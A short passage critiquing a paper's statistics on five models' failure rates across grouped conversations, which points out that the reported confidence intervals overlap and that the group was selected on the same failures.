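Saban also grouped 363 conversations by the results of five models. In one group of 11, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about 70% of the time and the others 85% to 100%. The paper treats this as a real difference on the grounds that the confidence intervals don't overlap, but the intervals it prints do overlap (40.0% to 91.5% and 74.1% to 100%). The group was also formed using these same failures, so the difference may well be smaller on new conversations.
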